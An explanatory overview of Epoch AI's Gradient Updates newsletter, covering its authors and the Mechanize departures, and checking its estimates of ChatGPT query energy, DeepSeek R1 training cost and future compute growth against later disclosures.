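# Gradient Updates: Epoch AI's newsletter on compute, scaling and the economics of AI

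## What is Gradient Updates, and who writes it?

Gradient Updates is a newsletter of signed essays about artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, published the first one on 6 December 2024. The authors write mostly about how many chips AI companies have, how large their models are, what it costs to run them, and how this may affect the economy. The companies disclose little of this information, so the authors often estimate a figure from public information and then argue about what it means.

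Epoch introduced itself in 2022 as a team of seven that planned to study trends in machine learning and forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder and the current chief executive, wrote that Epoch now keeps databases of AI models, chips and supercomputers, tests new models, does paid consultancy, and builds benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). The best known benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

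Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nearly $48 million in donations since June 2022 from the philanthropic body Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), almost half of it given in October 2026. Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. The newsletter covers these companies and industries, so readers should know about these ties. Epoch discloses the sponsorships and considers editorial independence when it chooses clients.

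*Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) introduced the newsletter a week after its first issue. The newsletter was to be "led and mainly written" by Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch. Each issue would address a single question, with less formality than a paper and more substance than a news brief. It would not cover the latest investments or product releases. In the first issue, Erdil explained how US export controls on high-performance chips had affected Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy AI. In the second, he explained how outsiders could tell that the leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and why companies had not released larger ones.

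### Compute, tokens, training and inference

Both of those issues are about compute, the computation that goes into training or running an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In June 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI had released that February, was the first model in its database to exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* states the institute's general view that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress", and lists better algorithms and data as other crucial factors. This view is convenient for outsiders because they can count chips and power stations much more easily than ideas.

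A language model reads and writes text in tokens. The investment firm BOND repeats OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Training produces the model. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text to predict one token after another. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests.

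A common approximation is that each token takes about six FLOP per parameter in training and about two at inference, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. A company would have to serve about 60 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. A very popular chatbot can serve that many in weeks, which is one reason a company might prefer a smaller model.

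Reasoning models are language models that companies have trained with RL to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, noted that they generate many tokens of intermediate steps for every token of the final answer, and thought that supply rather than demand had arguably become the limit on inference. If the model above writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps before its 500-token answer, the request costs about twenty times as much. Companies also use compute for experiments that never reach a customer. Media reports suggest that these took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

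### Whose views are they?

Epoch AI says on the *Gradient Updates* page that the essays are shorter and more opinionated than its formal reports and papers. It adds that they reflect their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them.

The notice describes real disagreement. Erdil put his median forecast for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years, and wrote in the same paragraph that many others at Epoch expected it much sooner. Quoting that number as "Epoch's forecast" would have misrepresented both Erdil and his colleagues. That mistake is easy to make because the essays are on the same website as work that Epoch does stand behind, and it is even easier when the chief executive, Jaime Sevilla, is an author. His bylines on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page include a January 2026 essay on whether AI companies can become profitable and a May 2026 essay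 on whether a compute shortage is coming.

Gradient Updates is easy to confuse with Epoch's other formats. Epoch's reports are long and formal. A Data Insight is a short, visual piece on one trend, such as the yearly growth in a company's spending on compute. The Epoch Brief is a digest of the institute's own output, which is closer to what most people mean by a newsletter. The July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark built on a board game, summarised two Data Insights and the latest Gradient Update, and advertised jobs. On the podcast, Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, researchers give what Epoch calls their "candid takes", often in conversation with a guest. The Brief, the podcast and Gradient Updates share one account on the publishing platform Substack, where the Brief and the Gradient Updates essays appear in a single stream.

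### The Mechanize departures

Erdil was in charge only briefly. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published on 17 April 2025, announced a company whose goal was "the full automation of the economy". Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and was its associate director, and Matthew Barnett had been a researcher there. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn whole jobs through RL, including hard parts such as long tasks with no clear test of success, coordination with other people, and changes of plan after an interruption. The founders measured the market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, of which $18 trillion goes to workers in the United States. Their backers included Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

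The founders were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Barnett made a similar argument that year in what became one of Gradient Updates' most-read essays.

In *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, a report for Fortune on 23 April, Dyos (2025) wrote that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay "for another month or so". Dyos also reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, had called Besiroglu a traitor to the work of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic on X saw "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable models. Unlike Elmore's complaint about Besiroglu's own choice, this criticism concerns the purpose of Epoch's research,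 so it applies to everything the institute publishes, including this newsletter.

Epoch did not immediately comment to Fortune. Sevilla gave a fuller statement on 5 June 2025, in Epoch AI's account of itself, without mentioning the critics. He wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator, but that its staff held very different beliefs about AI and it was natural for some to leave and act on them. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, an organisation that works on AI safety. Sevilla also granted that many of Epoch's projects might help advance the state of the art. He defended them by saying that their purpose was public understanding, and said that Epoch as an organisation was neutral on whether faster AI progress would be good.

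This partly concedes the second complaint. Sevilla said that helping people build stronger models was not the reason for Epoch's research, but he did not deny that the research could help them. His answer will satisfy only those who judge research by its purpose. He added that Epoch might negotiate a fair price when departing staff wanted to make money from work they had done there, but did not say whether Mechanize had paid for anything. He also said that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left for Mechanize, so at least one of the four had not signed the founding statement.

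Erdil kept writing for the newsletter after the company was public, which fits the plan to stay another month. His essay on multi-decade timelines is dated 26 April 2025, nine days after the Mechanize announcement, and it may not have been his last. In it, he argued that automation across the whole economy would speed up growth, and he doubted that AI systems improving their own software would do so first. His new company was based on the same belief, but the essay doesn't mention Mechanize. A median timeline of 20 years does little to promote the company, and I see no reason to doubt that Erdil meant it, but he could have disclosed his connection in one sentence.

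### More authors, wider subjects

Epoch AI kept publishing essays through the departures. Its June 2025 digest counted seven new issues since April in one place and eight in another. It counted 37 issues in all of 2025, or about one every ten days, although it called the newsletter weekly throughout the year.

No single writer took Erdil's place. Josh You wrote two of the most-read essays of 2025, one on ChatGPT's energy use and one on how far reasoning models could scale. Thirteen people wrote the ten essays on Epoch AI's list from 25 May to 27 August 2026, and seven of the ten have more than one author. Anson Ho wrote or co-wrote five, and Jean-Stanislas Denain four. Greg Burnham wrote alone about the questions that people can answer with benchmarks. The economist Phil Trammell, an earlier guest on the podcast, wrote with Ho about who would control capital after AI can do most human work.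 Lynette Bye and Josh You wrote the 27 August essay on the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The subjects also changed. Erdil's first issues dealt with chips and model sizes, but in June 2026 Cheryl Wu, Denain and Ho published findings from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings. A week earlier, in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho had divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. (O*NET is the US government's database of occupations.) They drew the list from published literature and brainstorming, called it a first attempt, and asked readers to correct it. In July, according to Epoch AI's summary, Denain and Ho objected that predictions of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest on AI getting smarter, with little analysis of how hard such things are to build.

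Some essays now follow the news more closely than you would expect from Erdil's announcement, though each still covers a single question. One from July 2026 is about whether anyone should have foreseen an incident in which OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### How many people read it?

The best readership figures cover 2025 and combine Gradient Updates with that year's 36 Data Insights. Epoch AI counted nearly half a million views and nearly 5,000 hours of reading for the two formats on its website. That averages about 36 seconds a view, so many visitors can't have seen much more than a chart. Five of the ten most-viewed pieces were Gradient Updates. The two formats' Twitter posts had more than six million impressions. These figures exclude Substack readers, and Epoch gave no count of subscribers.

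Readers also share the essays on other sites. One reposted an Epoch essay by Ho and Whitfill in full on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people follow AI safety, and rebuilt the footnotes by hand. The essay is about how much a million AI researchers would speed up AI progress.

### Is it still running?

On 4 December 2026, the newest entry on Epoch AI's Gradient Updates page was an essay from 27 August, though the page's heading still included the word "weekly". No item dated 4 November to 3 December on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page is labelled "Newsletter".

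Epoch AI seemed more active on its Substack, where it published four signed essays between 24 September and 9 October. They covered the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, the falling price of AI, the demand for AI agents, and whether AI can yet automate AI research. Bye co-wrote all four. On 25 October the site's menu still listed Gradient Updates, and neither the Substack's front page nor the Gradient Updates page had a notice that the series had ended or changed its name. The two had differed before, when an essay of 24 August on Nvidia and US GDP appeared on the Substack but not on the Gradient Updates page.

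Some of the autumn essays may be shorter versions of Epoch AI's formal reports. Epoch also has a long report on the subject of the Huawei essay. The report estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Epoch Brief of 12 September was already advertising "Huawei's long odds against Nvidia", twelve days before the essay reached Substack. If some essays are condensed reports, the old notice about authors' personal views fits them less well.

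## How did it estimate what AI companies do not disclose, and was it right?

Later disclosures make it possible to check two of the newsletter's estimates from early 2025. Josh You's estimate of the electricity a ChatGPT query uses was close to figures companies later published. Ege Erdil's estimate of the cost of turning a DeepSeek model into the reasoning model R1 was more than three times the cost later disclosed. It would have been much further off if two of his errors had not largely cancelled each other out.

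### The energy behind a ChatGPT query

At the start of 2025, people often repeated that one ChatGPT query took about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. On 7 February Josh You (2025), in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, put it at roughly 0.3, which a 10-watt LED bulb uses in under two minutes. He reasoned as follows:

1. ChatGPT's main model was then GPT-4o. OpenAI had not disclosed its size, and Epoch's earlier guess was 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. You took the high end, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter of them were active for any one token. That makes 100 billion active parameters.
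2. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 FLOP.
3. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at its peak it would need about 0.1 seconds. You assumed that it achieves 10% of the peak in practice, which makes one second.
4. An H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and the data centre's overhead. At 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 watt-hours.

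You's estimate of 10% is the least certain of these inputs. The evidence for it was the prices of open models, whose size is public. Hosting companies could rent an H100 for about $2 an hour, and they charged about $3.50 for a million tokens from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips for those tokens would have cost 22 cents, so if the hosts made no profit, they were getting about 6% of the peak. An H100 is half as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic of step 3, so the same prices imply about 13% there. The 10% estimate was a fair reading of this evidence.

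The older estimate came from the researcher Alex de Vries in 2023. He relied on an analysis by the firm SemiAnalysis that assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output (about 1,500 words) per query. It also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and the older A100 chip, which de Vries assumed ran at full power. In You's method, the longer answer and the larger model alone multiply the energy by seven. The most important difference, in You's view, was the length of the answer. In a large collection of chatbot conversations that You cited, the average answer had fewer than 300 tokens.

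Josh You's estimates were much higher for long inputs, because a model has to relate the input's tokens to one another before it answers, and this work grows with the square of the input's length. He estimated about 2.5 watt-hours for an input of 10,000 tokens, such as a short paper, and almost 40 for 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages. The model does this work once per document, not with every later message. He also wrote that OpenAI might already have found a more efficient method. Even for ordinary queries, he thought different assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, a range that includes de Vries's estimate of 3.

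### What companies published later

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. This is the most direct check on You's estimate because it concerns the same product, but it is also the hardest to interpret because Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated the figure or which equipment it covered.

Google gave far more detail that August in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured power use in the data centres that serve Gemini, its chatbot. The median text prompt in May 2025 took 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the other processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines kept in reserve, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours, so measurements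 of the same prompt can differ by a factor of 2.4 depending on what they include.

Google also reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies nearly 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above de Vries's figure for ChatGPT. Google's models differ from OpenAI's, but a fall this large suggests that You's estimate for 2025 could be right without de Vries's estimate for 2023 having been far wrong. It also means that any per-query figure can go out of date within months.

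The third check came from Microsoft. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, since published in the journal Joule, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 queries to open models with more than 200 billion parameters. They used measured speeds on H100 servers instead of You's guess about utilisation. Ordinary queries used a median of 0.31 watt-hours, and half of them used between 0.16 and 0.60. Long reasoning answers, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, used a median of 3.91 watt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues concluded that estimates based on small or poorly optimised set-ups had overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times.

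The agreement among the four headline figures (0.3, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.31 watt-hours) is a little weaker than it looks. Microsoft's 0.31 is for a typical answer of 300 tokens, and energy in the simulation grows roughly in line with length, so a 500-token answer would take about 0.5. The Google and Microsoft researchers both cited You's essay, and the Microsoft team and You relied on the same earlier Microsoft study for the assumption that chips run at about 70% of full power. His estimate, which You called pessimistic, looks more like a middle one beside the later figures. Still, the later figures all support his main claim that an ordinary text query in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour.

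### From one query to total demand

Multiplying the energy of a typical query by the number of queries understates the total, because a few long queries raise the mean well above the median. Josh You did this multiplication with his estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per query. He found that a billion messages a day would use 0.3 gigawatt-hours, or about 12.5 megawatts of continuous power. Oviedo and colleagues had almost the same figure for a typical query, but got 0.73 gigawatt-hours for the same billion queries. Their total included the long queries, and they added 31% for networking, spare machines and uneven demand through the day. If one query in ten was a long reasoning query, their daily total rose to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

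Google's median has the same weakness, but to a greater degree. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. The heaviest models could use twice as much energy without changing the result. The team chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and they wanted to describe a typical user. The median suits a user who wonders about one question, but a grid planner needs to know about the high-energy prompts it leaves out. Vahdat and Dean (2025) added in a footnote to Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, that the figure does not represent all Gemini text prompts.

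Comparing companies is even harder because, as Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference*, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral have each published numbers with different boundaries, workloads and units. Mistral's numbers, for example, cover emissions over a model's whole life cycle.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, tried to measure how much the shortcut matters. They were responding in part to a Washington Post article that used a median query to equate a hundred chatbot questions with heating a burrito. In their model of AI use at Australian universities, the median request takes 0.297 watt-hours, again close to You's number, but the mean is 0.797. The heaviest tenth of requests uses 58% of the electricity. General chat requests average 0.26 watt-hours, while "deep problem solving" requests average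 5.5.

A university that multiplied the typical per-prompt figure by the number of prompts its people typed would underestimate its consumption by a factor of about 3.4 today, and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. Part of the gap arises because agents can turn one prompt into many model calls. The mix of tasks in the model is assumed, not measured, so the exact factors are less reliable than the direction of the error.

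Josh You had already conceded much of this. He wrote that reasoning models probably used more energy per query, and reported an informal test on five questions in which OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. He thought that harder tasks and longer reasoning might cancel out efficiency gains. He also wrote that AI might use on the order of 10% of US electricity by 2030, and that he did not dismiss concerns about its overall impact. His claim was about the extra energy used by ordinary chatbot queries, which is reassuringly small. A hundred such queries a day would add about 0.1% to the average American household's electricity use.

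In 2026 that claim covers a smaller part of what people do with AI. You's 0.3 watt-hours is for one short text answer from a now-old model. It excludes images and voice, as well as training, which he discussed separately. Most importantly, it does not cover an agent that works through a task in many steps. If an agent makes 20 model calls as long as those the Microsoft team simulated, one request uses almost 80 watt-hours, about 260 times You's figure. This is only an illustration, and the team's calculation excludes the extra energy for using tools and handling long contexts. An agent's token count is a better starting point for estimating its footprint than a figure per query.

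### How DeepSeek built a cheap base model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek published both models' parameters and detailed technical papers, so Erdil had much more information than You had. In *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?*, he singled out three changes DeepSeek had made to the transformer, the standard design for language models.

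The first is multi-head latent attention. While a transformer generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token to avoid processing them all again. In a long conversation, this record takes up a lot of the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version from which it can recover what it needs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) also counts this among the core techniques behind the models' efficiency. The method requires extra arithmetic, which matters for the R1 estimate below.

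The second is DeepSeek's version of a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. One shared expert processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the 256 others. Routers tend to pick the same few experts, which leaves the rest with little training. DeepSeek balanced the load by making an expert slightly more likely to be picked when it was getting too few tokens, and slightly less likely when it was getting too many.

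The third is multi-token prediction, which trains V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. This helps V3 learn more from the same text, and the extra prediction can also speed up inference when it is correct.

Two weeks later, Erdil (2025), in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?*, responded to suspicions that DeepSeek had understated its costs. DeepSeek had reported that its 2,048 H800 chips (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) needed 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, for each trillion tokens of training text. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported time, the chips had to reach only 23% of their peak speed.

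So the reported cost was, if anything, high, and Erdil thought the harder question was why the run had been so expensive. He attributed the expense to communication between chips, because the experts are on different chips and each token's data has to travel to eight of them in every expert layer. He calculated that sending the data to the experts could take more than 11 days over the slower links between servers, not counting the return trip or the learning step. DeepSeek reduced the delay by overlapping communication with arithmetic and keeping much of the traffic on faster links.

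*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculates that V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, while DeepSeek reported a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. This calculation and the previous one show that the reported cost is plausible for the model DeepSeek described, but they are not audits because both use sizes that DeepSeek disclosed.

### What did it cost to turn V3 into R1?

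DeepSeek had not yet disclosed this cost, so Erdil had to guess. In this kind of RL, the model writes several answers to each question, and the compute depends on how many answers it writes and how long they are. Erdil used graphs in DeepSeek's paper to estimate about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. The paper did not state how many questions and answers each step used, so he used the figures from DeepSeek's earlier work, which were 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question.

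Multiplied together, these make about 2 trillion tokens. Erdil counted 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, four to generate it and four to learn from it. The four for generation is twice the usual number because V3's attention requires extra arithmetic. The total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. As a check, he priced the same tokens at the rates DeepSeek charged customers and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million.

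R1 also went through a second round of RL, which might have doubled the cost. Erdil kept his estimate at $1 million for everything after V3 because he thought he was about equally likely to be wrong in either direction. He called the number of questions the biggest source of uncertainty and said it might be 512 instead of 1,024.

In September 2025 Nature published a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. The expanded preprint of the same paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the missing numbers. For the first and largest phase, which produced an intermediate model called R1-Zero, they compare with Erdil's as follows:

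| | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| H800 chip-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The later stages cost another $92,000, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours and $294,000. So Erdil's estimate of $1 million for the whole step from V3 to R1 was too high by a factor of 3.4.

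Erdil's count of answers was about 100 times too high, but his cost estimate for this phase was only five times too high. Something else, probably efficiency, must have been off by a factor of about 20 in the other direction. At 4,000 tokens per answer and Erdil's 8 FLOP, 5.3 million answers need about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That would take 5,000 chip-hours at pretraining efficiency, but DeepSeek used 101,000. The chips therefore achieved only about 1% of their peak speed, or about 2% if the average answer was twice as long as Erdil thought.

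Erdil calculated that RL would cost as much as pretraining only if the chips ran at about 5% of their peak speed, and he called such low figures unrealistic. The real figure was probably even lower, but he was right that RL was far cheaper than pretraining, because DeepSeek needed so few answers.

The error in the count may go back to an ambiguous sentence. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the earlier paper that Erdil borrowed from, states that 64 outputs were sampled per question and that "the training batch size is 1024". Erdil took this to mean 1,024 questions. In the R1 paper, batch size counts answers, so 32 questions with 16 answers each make a batch of 512. If the earlier paper used the term in the same way, Erdil's count was 64 times too high from the start. But if he had read it that way and changed nothing else, his cost estimate would have been about $16,000, much further from the truth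 than $1 million.

Errors in You's estimate could also have cancelled out, since nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4o's size or how efficiently it ran. But he had an independent reason for each input, including the prices that supported his 10% figure. Erdil's cross-check with customer prices, by contrast, could not expose his mistake because it used the same 2 trillion tokens.

### The cost of a run and the cost of research

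DeepSeek's $294,000 figure covers only the step from V3 to R1, though it is easy to misquote as the cost of R1. Adding the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 brings the cost of the final training runs to about $5.9 million in chip time.

Even that is far less than DeepSeek spent on developing the model. Erdil wrote that his figures left out experiments, staff and administration. DeepSeek's table also leaves out at least some experiments, because it counts only H800 hours and the company first tried its RL method on A100 chips, using a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, AI companies typically use many times as much compute on research as on final training runs.

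The $2 an hour is also an assumed rental price, not necessarily what DeepSeek paid. A company doing research needs its chips all year. At the same price, 2,048 of them would cost about $36 million a year, whether or not they were used for a model the company released. A competitor that already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings could perhaps repeat the final runs for about $6 million, but a company that had to work out the method itself would need a much larger budget.

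## Does better software reduce the need for computing power?

Better software reduces the compute needed for any given result, but so far companies have used the savings to build better models and serve more customers, and their spending on compute has kept rising. Gradient Updates writers argued early on that this would happen, while many commentators predicted in early 2025 that AI companies would soon need fewer chips because DeepSeek had trained its models so cheaply. The newsletter's writers are less sure how long the growth can last, or whether AI could one day improve its own software rapidly without more chips.

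### Does cheaper AI mean less spending?

Matthew Barnett answered the commentators in an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already replied to them by citing the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently. Barnett agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use. The effect varies in other markets. More efficient use of water has often raised consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly saves drivers money.

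He based his own argument on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when their relative price changes. In the standard model, if AI's price falls threefold, spending on AI relative to other goods changes by a factor of 3^(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, people buy nine times as much AI at a third of the price, so relative spending triples. At 0.5, they buy only 1.7 times as much, so relative spending falls to 0.58 times its previous level.

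If better software caused the whole price cut and chip prices stayed the same, compute use changes by the same factor as spending. It rises only if the elasticity is above 1, which is also the condition for the Jevons paradox. So Barnett's objection was to the evidence from energy, and his mechanism is much the same as Nadella's.

To judge whether the value for AI is above or below 1, Barnett looked at the history of computers. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% now, by Barnett's figures. He suggested that consumers had bought most of what they wanted. For example, someone who has a mobile phone has little use for a second one.

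Barnett gave two reasons why spending on AI compute might not level off. Under what he called the performance effect, better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, because the same compute produces a better model. He expected DeepSeek's changes to the transformer to have this effect, since they should still work at the largest scales. Under the substitution effect, cheaper AI replaces other things businesses pay for, above all workers. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, so if AI could do all their work, compute's share of the economy might rise a hundredfold. If AI stalled at the level of chatbots, he expected spending to level off as it had for phones.

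He also pointed out that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while software was improving quickly. That refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. But it doesn't show that better software caused the rise, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without it. Barnett's own history of computing gives reason for caution, since computation was getting cheaper both when spending on computers rose and when it fell.

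Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, provided more direct evidence in January 2025, when he wrote that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". He has an interest in persuading investors of this, but he also helps decide how one of the largest compute budgets is spent.

The 2026 figures count against the commentators who expected better software to reduce the need for computing power. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that AI's price falls by a factor of 13 each year. Yet Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The trend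 is fourfold growth a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) called this combination of falling prices and rising spending "Classic Jevons Paradox".

If a 13-fold price cut were the only reason Anthropic's spending rose fourfold, the elasticity would be about 1.5. But there must be other reasons, because newer models also do jobs that no earlier model could do at any price, and one company can grow by taking business from its rivals. Barnett was right about the direction of spending, but how much of the rise is due to cheaper AI is still unknown.

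### How long can the growth in compute continue?

In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Josh You considered how much further companies could expand RL. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and had released o1 only four months before o3. Josh You wrote that at that pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, compute for reasoning training could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

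Because You had no figure for OpenAI's models, he relied partly on Erdil's estimate of the compute used for R1's RL. DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest that estimate was about a hundred times too high. If OpenAI's RL compute also started a hundred times lower, it had room for two more tenfold increases, which would take another six to ten months at the pace You assumed. This error doesn't affect his other large example, an Nvidia model with about 10^23 FLOP of RL.

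AI progress as a whole has not visibly slowed since. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored about 152 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 160 the following April, according to Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This doesn't refute You, who had allowed that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast even after compute growth slowed.

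The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic about RL, arguing that it takes roughly 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this ratio are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of better software replacing compute in a training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Yafah Edelman, Denain, Sevilla and Anson Ho, supposes that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than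 OpenAI had, and Anthropic was ahead in coding.

OpenAI did not need fewer chips as a result. The four authors estimated that its spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. They also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the later stages of training were growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. GPT-6 Astra is now out, but there is no public figure for its training compute, so the prediction has not been confirmed or refuted.

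In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, Edelman and Ho expected a different limit, the time it takes to add computing power. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a chip factory four to five. By their estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors are unlikely to risk a trillion dollars at once, so they will fund one step and see whether it pays before deciding on the next. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho thought the delays would push this back to about 2035.

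There was little sign of this slowdown by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was on trend to triple each year, faster than the starting rate in the argument for a slowdown. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Investors also seemed less hesitant than the argument requires. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

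The slowdown may still come. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't last. Once they have most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

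Emberson and Sevilla focused mainly on inference. They estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Those chips made up about 40% of the AI compute in their count. A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, while its memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer. They calculated the reading and writing times and adjusted them to fit 111 real tests. They got 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000, a length that coding agents can easily reach. They expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

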